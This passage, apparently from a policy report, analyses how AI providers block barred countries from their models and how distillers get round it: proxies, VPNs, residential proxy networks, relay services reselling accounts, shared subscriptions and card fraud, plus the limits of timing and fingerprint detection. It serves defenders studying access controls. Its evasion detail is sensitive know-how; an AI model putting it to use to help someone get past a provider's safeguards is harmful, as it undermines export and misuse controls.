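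The block does at least force the distiller to pay an intermediary, though proxies and relay services are both cheap.

### How much to block at once

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles. The studio wasn't distilling Claude, but it faced the same barrier a distiller would. It sent its requests through a proxy address in the United States and ran its back end on Google's cloud. Even an accurate geolocation database would have placed the proxy traffic in the United States.

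Blocking that one address would harm few other people, but the studio could quickly rent another. Blocking the surrounding range, often 256 addresses, would also stop the studio from using a replacement in that range. Blocking the host's whole autonomous system would force the studio to find a new host, but it would also cut off the host's other customers. A provider could not sensibly block all of Google's cloud, because many legitimate businesses run software there that calls the provider's API.

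The table's entries for hosting companies differ between chat websites and APIs because the two are used differently. People usually open a chat website from a home, an office or a phone, so a connection from a rented server is at least unusual. API customers tend to be businesses and developers whose own programs send the requests, as Anthropic notes in its study of where and how people use Claude. Blocking hosting networks from an API would therefore block ordinary customers first.

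Under IPv6, the newer addressing system, a single household normally receives 2⁶⁴ addresses or more, so the provider has to block the household's whole range rather than individual addresses. On a mobile network, many unrelated subscribers can share one address, and blocking it can shut them all out. Addresses also pass to new users, so entries on a list of offenders should expire.

With an allowlist, a business customer names the few addresses its servers use, and its API key works only from those. This would help against stolen keys, which Anthropic says relay services often use. A relay that had opened its own fraudulent account could register its own server's address, but the provider would then have a fixed address to compare with other accounts.

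### What the providers' rules forbid

The *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow Anthropic's list of supported countries. A relay operator in Singapore therefore breaks the contract by serving people in China, even if the relay's owners are Singaporean. Anthropic (2024) put a similar limit in its terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud.

OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries in July 2024. Google limits its Gemini API to a published list of countries, which has not included mainland China.

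In September 2025, Anthropic extended its country restrictions to cover ownership, after finding that companies from barred countries were getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), bars any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and named distillation as one possible use of their access. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

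A provider can't enforce this rule by address, because the register of addresses shows which carrier or hosting company holds a block, but not who owns that company's customers. Suppose a company in Hangzhou owns 60 per cent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 80 per cent of a software firm in Dublin. The Dublin firm's requests come from an Irish office or a rented server, as a locally owned competitor's would. A sale of shares could also bring a firm under the rule without changing its address.

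Even with the ownership records, the provider has to decide how to count indirect ownership. Multiplying the two stakes gives 48 per cent, which is below the limit, but the Hangzhou company has a majority at each step. Anthropic's broader wording, which covers companies whose ownership structure subjects them to control from a barred country, would probably apply to the Dublin firm. Either way, the provider needs company records and a know-your-customer check.

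Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want companies to enforce geographic limits even on traffic that arrives through proxies. They suggest checking payment methods, how customers create accounts, and signs of VPN use. This is sensible, but most of the added information would come from the account, and the address would be only one clue.

### Sanctions, streaming and gambling

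Other industries have used location checks for longer, and one case suggests that checking only when an account is opened isn't enough. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken had controls to stop people in sanctioned countries from opening accounts, but it didn't block IP addresses across its platform when existing customers traded. It processed 826 transactions, worth about $1.7 million, for people who appeared to be in Iran at the time. Kraken settled with the US Treasury for about $362,000 in 2022 and added automatic blocking.

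An AI provider that checks location only at sign-up leaves the same gap. Someone can open an account in a permitted country and sell the login to a buyer in China. Checking the location of each request would catch the buyer, unless the buyer used a proxy. The Kraken case covers only customers whose IP addresses pointed to Iran, so it can't show how many others had hidden theirs.

Blocking by address can also shut out legitimate customers. In 2018, while enforcing US sanctions, the workplace messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people whose login addresses it had linked to embargoed countries. Some of them lived in Canada or the United States and had only visited Iran. Slack apologised and restored accounts. An AI provider could avoid much of this harm by refusing requests from a blocked location, such as Shanghai, but leaving the account open so that a customer travelling on business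 can use it again at home.

Streaming companies block by country because they buy film rights by country. Netflix has refused known VPN and proxy addresses since 2016, and viewers and VPN companies have kept looking for addresses that still work. In 2021, when Netflix restricted household addresses that VPN services appeared to be using, some ordinary subscribers complained of losing much of the catalogue at home. They could still watch the programmes Netflix could offer worldwide, so the penalty was milder than a closed account.

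Online gambling has the strictest checks of these industries. US states that license it require operators to confirm that a player is inside the state, so operators read the phone's satellite position and nearby Wi-Fi networks. Even so, when New Jersey opened its market in 2013, the checks turned away some players who were inside the state.

Gambling companies can require location data from a phone because each player is a person who can carry one. An API customer is often a program on a rented server, and location data from the server would show only where the server is. *Defending the AI frontier*, by GeoComply, which supplies location checks to betting firms, recommends that AI laboratories instead compare IP addresses with databases of known VPNs and measure signal travel times to see whether traffic has travelled further than its address suggests. It gives no measurements of how well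 these checks work against distillers.

### Is Singapore a sign of leakage?

If barred users get around a country block by connecting through a permitted country, use in that country should rise above what its own population would produce. Qian points to Singapore, which had the highest Claude use per head in the world in April 2026.

Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6 in the September 2025 edition and 5.81 by September 2026, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI company Anthropic opening SG office in Oct*. The ownership rule took effect between those dates, with no visible fall in Singapore's score.

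Income explains a good part of the figure. Anthropic found that a country with 1 per cent higher GDP per head tends to have a 0.7 per cent higher index. Australia is a useful comparison because it is rich, English-speaking and an unlikely base for relays to China. Singapore's GDP per head is about 1.4 times Australia's, so its index should be about 27 per cent higher (1.4 to the power 0.7 is 1.27). But Australia ranked first, at more than six times its expected level (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*), so Singapore's index is not unusually high by comparison.

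Many companies also have their regional headquarters in Singapore, including many AI companies (Ang, 2026, *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October*). Staff elsewhere in Asia may reach the internet through their employer's Singapore network. Chinese subsidiaries are another possible source. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of them in Singapore are used to get round controls on US technology. Their employees may really be in Singapore. If so, their use breaks the ownership rule, but the country block has worked as designed.

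Even if all the Claude.ai use attributed to Singapore came from China, the index would show only a small amount of leakage. Singapore has roughly 0.08 per cent of the world's working-age people, so an index of 5.81 amounts to less than half a per cent of all Claude.ai use. The index also leaves out API traffic, where much of a distiller's collection would appear.

Anthropic's investigations give much better evidence that barred users gain access. Moonshot relayed its customers' requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic can count only the users it identified, so neither finding shows what share of attempts succeeded.

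A provider could test the Singapore figure by checking its own API records for a sharp fall in Singapore's traffic in the first week of October, when China is on holiday and Singapore is at work. Such a fall would make local demand a poor explanation for the figure. Comparing traffic by time of day wouldn't help, since Singapore and China keep the same time. The holiday test would mostly detect Chinese developers who use relays for their daily work, and could easily miss automated collection that runs through the holiday.

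## Detecting VPNs and proxies

A geolocation database can't show whether an address belongs to the customer or to an intermediary. To find out, the provider can check the address against a list of known VPN and proxy servers, examine how the customer's software opens the connection, compare the software's settings with the address, or measure the round-trip time of signals.

Much of the research on detecting VPNs and proxies assumes the detector is an internet carrier watching traffic between a user and a VPN server. A method that works very well for a carrier can be useless to an AI company, which sees only the traffic between the VPN and its own servers.

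### Lists of known exits

Companies that compile lists of VPN and proxy addresses subscribe to the services, connect many times, and record the address their traffic exits from each time. They also scan the internet for servers that respond the way VPN software does. Checking addresses against such a list works equally well for a chat website and an API.

Commercial VPN servers are fairly easy to list because they tend to keep the same addresses and be close together. In 2021, researchers tested 41 VPN configurations whose sellers had disguised the traffic to avoid detection. For 34 of them, an undisguised VPN server was running within the same block of eight addresses, so someone who finds an undisguised server has good reason to check nearby addresses.

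A list can't distinguish between a VPN's customers, because a distiller in Shanghai and a lawyer in Singapore who use the same server both appear under its address. Lists also go out of date, which is a minor problem for a VPN company's servers but a serious one for household connections.

### What the customer's software reveals

Before a program sends an encrypted request, it has to agree with the server on how to encrypt it. This exchange is called the TLS handshake, after TLS, the standard encryption for web and API traffic. The program starts it by sending a list of the encryption methods and optional features it supports. Chrome, Firefox and the common Python libraries each send a different list. The provider can reduce the list to a short code, called a fingerprint, and look up which software normally produces it.

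If a request to a chat website is labeled as coming from Chrome but has the fingerprint of a Python library, someone is probably automating the website. On an API, a Python fingerprint is what you would expect from an honest customer. The fingerprint also stays the same when the customer uses a VPN or simple proxy, because these pass the handshake on unchanged, so it can identify the software but not where it is running.

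Software developers can change their traffic's fingerprint once they know it is being used for detection. Xue, Stanley and colleagues, in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*, recount how China's national firewall recognised connections to Tor, an anonymity network, by their unusual encryption options. Tor's developers responded by imitating the handshakes of mainstream browsers.

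Another clue comes from TCP, the protocol that opens a connection and confirms that data has arrived. Each side states how much data it can accept in one packet, usually 1,460 bytes on an ordinary wired connection. A VPN wraps every packet inside another one, which takes up space, so the figure often falls. WireGuard, a popular VPN protocol, lowers it to 1,380 bytes with its usual settings. But some mobile and home broadband networks lower it too.

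A web browser also reports its time zone and preferred languages. If a connection comes from Los Angeles but the browser is set to Shanghai time and Chinese, the user could be in China and using a VPN, or could be a Chinese student in California who never changed her laptop's settings. This check is even less informative for connections from Singapore, which has the same time as Shanghai and many residents who read Chinese. Customers can also change these settings to whatever they like, and API requests don't normally include them.

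### Timing a connection

Distance is harder to fake. Database companies use round-trip time, which is how long a message takes to reach a machine and come back, to help locate an address, and the same measurement can also reveal an intermediary. On a direct connection, the customer's computer answers every message, so all round trips should take about the same time. With an intermediary, machines in different places may answer, so the round-trip times may differ.

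The provider can send a ping, a small test message, to the address it sees. It can also time the opening of the TCP connection, at the transport layer, and an application-layer exchange with the customer's own program, such as part of the TLS handshake.

| Route | Machine that answers a ping | Machine that opens the TCP connection | Machine that completes the TLS handshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Laboratory's computer | Laboratory's computer | Laboratory's computer |
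| VPN | VPN server | Laboratory's computer | Laboratory's computer |
| Simple proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Laboratory's computer |
| Relay service | Relay's server | Relay's server | Relay's server |

A large difference between any two of the ping, TCP and TLS round-trip times means that different machines answered, so there is an intermediary. Comparing TCP with TLS is enough to detect a simple proxy. With a VPN, TCP and TLS both run all the way to the laboratory, so the provider also needs the ping.

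Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *CalcuLatency*, give the example of a person in India who visits an American website through a VPN server in Canada. The website sends a short message to the browser, which sends it straight back. The message travels from the United States to Canada, on to India, and back the same way, in 250 milliseconds. A ping gets only as far as the VPN server in Canada and returns in 35 milliseconds. The difference is

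250 − 35 = 215 milliseconds

Allowing for detours and equipment, internet signals travel roughly 133 kilometres per millisecond. Half of the 215-millisecond round trip therefore suggests that the browser is about 14,000 kilometres of cable beyond the address visible to the website.

The browser can't easily shorten the longer time. Each message contains a random number that the reply must include, so the browser can't reply before the message arrives. A late reply only widens the gap. CalcuLatency sends 100 of these messages and uses the fastest reply, which reduces the effect of temporary delays. If a machine doesn't reply to pings, it sends packets designed to expire at successive points along the route and times the error messages that come back.

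An API provider can time the TCP and TLS handshakes of every connection, but it can't ask a browser to return messages, since there usually isn't one. It has to time the handshakes on the machine where the customer's connection ends. If another company receives the provider's traffic first, that company has to take the measurements and pass them on.

### How well timing works for a website

Ramesh and colleagues tested CalcuLatency 891 times from four countries, using ten commercial VPN services, their own proxies and direct connections. Volunteers they recruited online then contributed 283 tests from 37 countries. The website treated any gap above 50 milliseconds as a sign of an intermediary.

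Across both tests, 828 of the 964 VPN and proxy connections exceeded the threshold, a detection rate of about 86 per cent. Only 2 of the 210 direct connections did, a false-positive rate (the share of direct connections wrongly flagged) of about 1 per cent. Because there were so few direct connections, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 3.4 per cent.

The researchers' headline miss rate is 2.9 per cent, but it rises to 14 per cent if every missed VPN connection is counted. The lower figure excludes VPN servers within 650 miles (about 1,050 kilometres) of the user, along with a few tests that had wrong labels or false server locations. Excluding nearby servers made sense for the researchers because they wanted to catch people who pretend to be in another country to earn more from advertising. It partly makes sense for an AI provider too. A VPN server in Singapore is about 3,800 kilometres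 from a user in Shanghai, well beyond the limit, but some of the countries that providers serve are closer.

The tests also showed that some VPN companies misstate where their servers are. Six server addresses listed as being in Latin American countries replied to the researchers' machine in the American Midwest in 28 to 52 milliseconds, too fast for the claimed locations. A provider that trusts a VPN company's own list of locations could therefore locate a customer in the wrong country.

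Later researchers built a similar check into the login process and measured 130,000 connections from more than 24,000 VPN servers and ordinary machines. They reported in 2025 that the check was up to 93 per cent accurate, depending on the region, in cases that existing methods missed. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many honest users the check would flag, so the result is hard to compare with CalcuLatency's.

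### Household connections for hire

A residential proxy relies on a device in someone's home that keeps a connection open to the proxy company's gateway server. When a customer connects to Claude, the gateway passes the request to the device, which opens a connection from the household's IP address and forwards data in both directions. Neither the household nor the proxy company can read the data.

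Some people share their internet connection with proxy companies for money. *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026) studied EarnApp, an app from the proxy company Bright Data that pays people for this and has reportedly signed up more than 100 million users. Other households probably don't know their connection is being shared. Proxy companies pay the makers of free games and weather apps to include their forwarding code, and some free VPN apps route strangers' traffic through the user's phone.

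Criminals also supply connections by infecting devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes Aisuru, a network of at least 700,000 hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices. Its operators began renting the devices out as proxies. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the proxy-tracking company Synthient, scanned the addresses that one proxy seller offered and found that they exactly matched his map of Aisuru. Consent screens do little to prevent this, since a criminal who controls the device can accept the terms and collect the commission.

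Residential proxy networks have an enormous number of addresses, though nobody seems to know exactly how many. Spur, which also tracks proxies, told KrebsOnSecurity in October 2025 that it had seen 250 million different residential proxy addresses in 90 days. One home or phone can account for several of these, because carriers periodically give many households a new address and phones move between networks. Spur's list put Bright Data's network at about 12 million addresses, while Ali and colleagues put it at over 72 million. Part of the difference may come from counting the addresses available at a given time instead of all those the company can draw on.

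Bright Data and another large seller, Oxylabs, dispute Spur's figures for their networks. Bright Data says trackers have often attributed other companies' addresses to it. KrebsOnSecurity also had to replace an earlier set of numbers, which Spur said had confused household connections with fixed AT&T addresses. Since specialists can confuse the two, a provider shouldn't treat a "residential proxy" label as proof.

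Sellers constantly replace the addresses in their pools, and resellers mix addresses from several suppliers. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* reports that one seller, Maskify, advertises more than six million residential addresses at 30 cents a gigabyte, far below the market median. If a provider blocked 25,000 of them, one for each account in a campaign like Alibaba's, Maskify would still have more than 99.5 per cent of its pool.

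Blocking home addresses would hurt the households more than the seller. Everyone in a home normally shares one public address, so a block could lock out a paying customer because of an app on a child's tablet or an infected camera. The customer would have no obvious way to find the cause.

### Can a website recognise a residential proxy?

Timing should help detect residential proxies, because the TCP connection ends at the device in the home while the TLS handshake continues to the distiller's computer. To test this, Ali and colleagues ran EarnApp on a simulated Android phone and recorded the traffic it forwarded and ordinary browsing from the same phone. They trained a program to tell the two apart using the timing and size of the first 20 packets and other statistics.

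The program recognised 98 per cent of the forwarded connections and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the direct ones. The researchers then tested it on 2,000 direct connections and just 10 forwarded ones. It found all 10 but also flagged 4 direct connections, so only 71 per cent of its alarms were correct.

These results are promising, but a provider might not do as well. The researchers recorded the traffic on the phone and kept only what they expected a website to see, instead of measuring it at real websites. The direct connections came from a script that scrolled and clicked, whereas the forwarded ones came from the proxy company's customers, many of whom were probably scraping data. The program may therefore have partly learned to distinguish scraping from browsing, which would be much less useful on an API, where honest customers also send automated requests.

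An opponent who adapts to detection would be a bigger problem. Ali and colleagues simulated a proxy company making a simple change to the timing of its traffic, and the success rate of an earlier detector that relied heavily on round-trip times fell from 99 per cent to 8 per cent. They simulated detection by the household's carrier, but they expect websites to have similar trouble with timing-based methods.

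According to Ali and colleagues, nobody has yet seen residential proxy companies use such countermeasures, probably because carriers haven't tried hard to block them. The published detection rates therefore come from proxy companies that had no particular reason to hide. Providers would give them a reason by refusing every connection with a suspicious time gap. The gap would probably stay useful for longer if providers used it quietly, as one factor in deciding which accounts to investigate.

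### What an internet carrier can detect

The household's own carrier is much better placed to detect a proxy because it can see the connection between the device and the proxy company's gateway. This connection lasts unusually long and carries unusual amounts of uploaded data. In the EarnApp recordings, a detector found 98 per cent of these connections, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent.

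Even that rate would produce regular false alarms, because devices open so many connections. Each two-hour recording contained about 10,000 ordinary connections, so the detector would flag roughly one by mistake. But each recording also contained about 200 real gateway connections. If the carrier waited for, say, 20 alarms from one home, it could identify proxies with little risk of confusing them with normal use.

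It is harder to tell which of the home's other connections belong to strangers. Ali and colleagues compared the amount of data passing through the gateway connection with the amount in each outgoing connection, moment by moment. Their best model detected over 99 per cent of forwarded connections, but this fell to 86 per cent when they simulated changes to the timing and 63 per cent when they also changed the packet sizes. All the recordings came from one proxy company's app on a simulated phone, so results on real home networks could well differ.

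Other experiments put the observer between the user and the proxy. Xue and colleagues sent traffic from five cities through proxies in Singapore, Amsterdam and Atlanta to 5,000 popular websites. They looked for cases where the proxy confirmed receipt quickly but the website's answer took noticeably longer. To measure false alarms, they ran the method on 102 million real connections over ten days at Merit, an American regional carrier.

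When set to flag at most 1 per cent of the real connections, or about a million in ten days, the detector caught roughly 20 per cent of proxy connections. Loading one web page typically opens dozens of connections, so it caught at least one in more than 70 per cent of website visits. Nearly a third of the false alarms came from email connections, which don't follow the same pattern of request and answer.

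The method would work less well for an AI model's API. A program that sends all its requests to one server gives the observer fewer different connections to compare. A model may also take several seconds to start answering, which creates a long gap even without a proxy.

Carriers can recognise some VPNs by their traffic patterns. For a week in August 2021, researchers at Merit looked for OpenVPN, a widely used VPN protocol. They filtered traffic for the protocol's characteristic packets, then contacted the suspected servers to see how they responded. They identified 86 per cent of their own ordinary OpenVPN connections and 73 per cent of those that VPN companies had tried to disguise. Among more than 10 million other connections, they flagged 3,638 and found supporting evidence that all but 393 were OpenVPN, a false-positive rate of no more than 0.004 per cent.

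That is an excellent result for detecting OpenVPN, but it doesn't identify wrongdoing. More than 2,500 of the flagged connections linked the same two machines, apparently a set of smart lockers at an American university and the server that controlled them.

The last two methods give an AI provider little help against a laboratory in Shanghai. The VPN server removes the OpenVPN wrapping before the traffic reaches the provider, so the carrier best placed to detect it would be a Chinese one. American carriers could do more about residential proxies in American homes, if they had a reason to look and were willing to act on what they found.

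### From a proxy to a fraudulent account

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, about as many as Anthropic reported in February. A detector that flags 95 per cent of the fraudulent accounts and 1 per cent of the honest ones would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and about 99,800 honest ones.

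The detector would correctly flag 95 per cent of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or 22,800. It would also flag 1 per cent of the 9,976,000 honest accounts, or 99,760. Under 19 per cent of the 122,560 flagged accounts would therefore be fraudulent. For half of the flagged accounts to be fraudulent, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.23 per cent.

The table compares this with a detector that performs as well on accounts as Ali and colleagues' website test did on connections. The last row assumes that VPN and proxy detection is perfect, and that all the fraudulent accounts and 5 per cent of the honest ones use a VPN or proxy.

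| Assumed detector | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95% of fraud, flags 1% of honest accounts | 22,800 | 99,760 | 18.6% |
| Finds 98% of fraud, flags 0.2% of honest accounts | 23,520 | 19,952 | 54.1% |
| Finds every VPN and proxy, which 5% of honest customers use | 24,000 | 498,800 | 4.6% |

The perfect detector does worst, although it makes no mistakes about which customers use a VPN. The provider wants to know which customers are distillers, and measuring VPN use more accurately can't establish that.

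Combining tests helps only if they don't wrongly flag the same people. If a second test had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were unrelated, about 96 per cent of the accounts that failed both would be fraudulent. But an honest person who connects through a VPN in another country will have an address on the list, a large time gap and the wrong time zone, all because of the VPN. A payment card shared by 50 accounts would add much stronger evidence, since using a VPN doesn't make card sharing more likely.

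### Refusing service or asking for proof

People use VPNs for ordinary reasons. Employees use them to connect through their company's network, and travellers use them on hotel Wi-Fi. Ramesh and colleagues cite research finding that most VPN users want privacy or security. Some people need a VPN to reach the open internet. When Myanmar began blocking VPNs and proxies in May 2024, it cut off citizens who had depended on them since the military coup.

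Some users don't realise that they are behind an intermediary. One volunteer in the CalcuLatency study reported a direct connection, but the system had flagged it. The address belonged to Apple's iCloud Private Relay, a privacy feature the volunteer had apparently forgotten was on.

Refusing every address on a VPN list would exclude all these customers. Timing is fairer to customers who only want privacy, because someone in Singapore who uses a VPN server in Singapore won't have a large gap. It mostly flags people who are far from where they appear to be, which is closer to what the provider wants to know. It would still flag an American employee in London whose company sends all its traffic through New York.

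If the provider in the first example refused service to every flagged account, it would lose almost 100,000 honest customers to stop 22,800 fraudulent accounts. Reviewing the flagged accounts by hand instead, at ten minutes each, would take over 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 11 people.

Asking for more proof would divide the burden differently between the distiller and honest customers. Getting all 22,800 fraudulent accounts through an identity check would cost the distiller $684,000, at the $30 assumed earlier for each false identity. If honest customers needed five minutes each, they would lose about 8,300 hours in total. Some would also give up, because they have no suitable document or don't want to hand one over.

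For most providers, asking customers flagged by VPN and proxy detection for more proof of identity is better than refusing them, provided that the check is hard to pass with a borrowed identity. An honest customer who is flagged loses a few minutes. Refusal makes more sense when the provider also has evidence unrelated to the VPN, such as a stolen card or a link to a banned account.

### Why a relay looks like an ordinary customer

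A relay service can pass all of these tests without trying to hide. It sends the provider a new request instead of forwarding the laboratory's connection, so the TCP connection, the TLS handshake and a ping all end at the relay's server. Each might take two milliseconds, leaving no timing gap for the provider to detect.

Xue and colleagues exclude intermediaries that decrypt traffic from their study, because people trying to avoid censorship rarely accept the security risk. A relay's customers, however, accept that the operator can read what they send.

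The other clues don't help either. The relay's address belongs to a hosting company, as do those of many honest API customers. The handshake comes from standard server software, and there is no browser to report a time zone. A carrier on the Chinese side would see encrypted traffic going to a foreign web server, and the long waits for answers would look like the delays of any slow website.

A relay becomes easier to detect if it sends its requests through residential proxies to make its accounts look unrelated, because the time gap reappears, this time between the household's device and the relay's server. But on an API, where requests from rented servers are normal, a relay may not need household addresses.

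## Relay services and other access from permitted addresses

A relay service has little trouble passing as an ordinary customer. Its main problem is keeping enough accounts, since the provider closes them when it realises someone is reselling access. Other businesses sell new accounts to relay services, as well as the phone numbers and payment cards needed to open more.

### Who does what in the relay market

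Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a supply chain in which most people never deal with each other directly. Account merchants register or acquire accounts in bulk. Other suppliers rent out foreign phone numbers, sell payment cards, or study the provider's software to see when its checks change. The relay operator buys accounts, spreads customers' requests across them and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay. Retailers buy access wholesale and sell it in small amounts on shopping sites such as Taobao.

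Hardly anyone runs the whole supply chain, so if a provider closes all of one relay's accounts, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian says the supply chain can set up a replacement within hours.

Team Cymru, a security company that maps malicious servers, found independent evidence that the parts of a relay service are easy to assemble. Most of the relays it identified run one of two free programs by the same developer, according to Markovic's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026). The newer program bills each customer and lets operators use a subscription to answer API requests. A new operator can find the software and most of the suppliers on the program's public page, which lists 26 commercial sponsors. Of these, 15 sell access through relays, seven sell residential proxies and two sell accounts for AI services.

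This probably makes the operator the easiest member of the chain to replace. A merchant needs longer to rebuild a stock of unused accounts, so a provider would do more lasting damage by identifying accounts from the same batch and closing them before any relay uses them.

Distillers are only some of the relay services' customers. Lawfare lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the people who finance the trade. Many want better programming help than Chinese models give them. In June, The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reported that American models held the top six places in one ranking of coding ability. These customers help a distiller because their payments cover the relay's fixed costs and their traffic makes the distiller's requests harder to pick out.

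Relays' payment records might show how much of the demand comes from laboratories, but outsiders can see only part of them. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 relay services and found that 40 per cent accept cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are Chinese-linked rise above normal in the days after an American company launches a model. The rise could come from a laboratory collecting the new model's answers or from many programmers trying it, and Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause.

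### How a relay can undercut the provider

Relays usually charge 1 yuan, or about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of tokens, a discount of 86 per cent. Some offers are cheaper. *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud*, from skybrian-links, quotes an investigation by Vectoral that found a package with $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. Vectoral puts the rate at roughly $0.13 to the dollar, but 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.13 yuan, or less than two US cents.

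Shared subscriptions are the best-documented source of cheap tokens. Anthropic's Max plan costs $200 a month, and a relay divides one plan among several customers. If a plan yielded usage worth $2,000 at API prices (an assumed figure), the relay would pay 10 cents per dollar of usage. The software that Team Cymru found on thousands of servers is built to share subscriptions this way, and the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the accused companies also shared subscriptions. Neither source shows how much usage a relay gets from a plan before Anthropic closes it.

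Free credit can be cheaper per dollar of usage, but there is less of it. Qian says merchants register accounts in bulk to collect the $5 that Anthropic gives new API customers. A US phone check costs 26 cents, so the credit costs about 5 cents per dollar of usage. Even if all 24,000 accounts in the February campaigns had claimed it, they would have received only $120,000, about a sixth of the baseline token bill of $768,000. Relays also resell other people's unused quotas and misuse discounts meant for companies and universities.

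Fraud can bring the cost close to zero. A relay's suppliers may pay with a stolen card, or use their own card and then dispute the payment so that the bank takes the money back from the provider. They may also send prompts through a company's unprotected customer-service chatbot and leave the company with the bill (Willison 2026, summarising Vectoral's findings). But Vectoral relied mainly on one Chinese forum thread, and Qian says the share of relay access that comes from stolen cards is difficult to verify. Fraud would explain a discount of 98 per cent, though we don't know how many relays depend on it.

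A relay might also sell its records. Each record holds a customer's prompt and the model's answer. A programmer's records may also show whether the code eventually worked, which makes them good training data. Qian reports that several Chinese developers have said relays use cheap tokens to attract customers and make their profit from the records, but she says systematic resale is unverified. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, but anyone with an account could have made them.

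China's Ministry of State Security gave the claim some official support in June, when it warned that some relays may keep users' data without permission and resell it to model developers for training, according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*. The ministry is well placed to know, but it published no cases or figures, and it has its own reasons to discourage people from sending Chinese data abroad.

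The advertised discount also overstates what some customers save. When a program sends the same long text repeatedly, a provider can cache it and charge much less to read it again. A relay that switches between accounts loses the cache, so the customer pays the full relay price each time. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal official price, a relay's 90 per cent discount saves nothing on that text. A distiller that sends a different short prompt each time wouldn't have this problem.

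Relays can also charge for one model and supply another, and researchers have been able to test this directly.

### What the CISPA audit measured

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for relays in the code that AI researchers publish with their papers. The team, mostly from Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, started with 2,113 papers from two conferences and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Twenty-one of these projects called a relay. The team then searched other code for the same server addresses and eventually identified 17 services, used in 187 papers.

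The researchers tested only three of the 17 relays in depth, although Qian describes the study as an audit of all 17. They chose popular relays and bought access through each to eight models from the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek families between September and December 2025. They didn't test Claude.

To identify the model behind a relay, the researchers sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of 60 known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was the wrong model. In another three, it was the right model but the match was less close than usual. The method was correct 96 per cent of the time on six test services they had built.

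Some of the 11 mismatches may not be cheap substitutes. In four, the answers looked like those of a larger or newer model from the family the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Two relays' GPT-5 answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5's on a hard mathematics test. A model that small should have done much worse. The method always matches answers to the closest of its 60 models, so these relays may have used a model that wasn't on the list.

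A relay can also return bad answers from a genuine model. Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three relays, but it scored about 37 per cent on medical exam questions, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays had turned its reasoning off or down to save money. That would be a serious problem for a distiller, which often wants to collect the reasoning.

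The audit is good evidence that relays cheat some customers, but it doesn't explain the discounts. Most prices at the three relays were between 0.6 and 1.1 times the official price, and one relay charged seven times the official price for an old Gemini model. Price also didn't predict how far accuracy fell. *KBF* (2026) used a different test on relays from six platforms and found that 7 of 28 services were inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. Most of the seven claimed to offer an expensive proprietary model.

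A laboratory can run the same tests as the auditors. Zhang and colleagues recommend at least 24 questions to check a model's identity, which would cost almost nothing compared with a campaign of millions of questions. The laboratory would have to keep checking, because a relay can send some requests to the real model and others to a substitute, a practice that *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) calls mixed routing. If the relay substituted one answer in five and the laboratory could recognise the substitutes, it would need to buy 25 per cent more answers. At a tenth of the official price per answer, the total would still be only one-eighth of the official cost. Substitution becomes expensive for the laboratory when it can't tell which answers came from the substitute.

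### Team Cymru's count of relay servers

Team Cymru scanned the internet for servers running relay software. In eight days it confirmed 10,867 of them, including 9,456 that ran the newer of two relay programs and 1,353 that ran the older one. Its count later passed 80,000.

These are servers, and the number of commercial relays could be much smaller, because the software is free and a programmer can install it for a few colleagues. The increase to more than 80,000 might reflect new relays, better scanning, or servers that moved to new addresses and were counted again, so it doesn't show that the market grew sevenfold.

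The relays were spread across many networks, which matters to anyone thinking of blocking them. The first 10,867 were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 per cent. If the largest host removed all its relays, roughly 1,200 would disappear and over 9,600 would remain.

Team Cymru then examined traffic records for 304 relays running on servers rented from a few American companies. More than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to them during eight days in late August. The customers uploaded about 14 terabytes to the relays and downloaded more than seven. This is direct evidence that many people in China use relays in the United States, a practice that country blocking is supposed to prevent.

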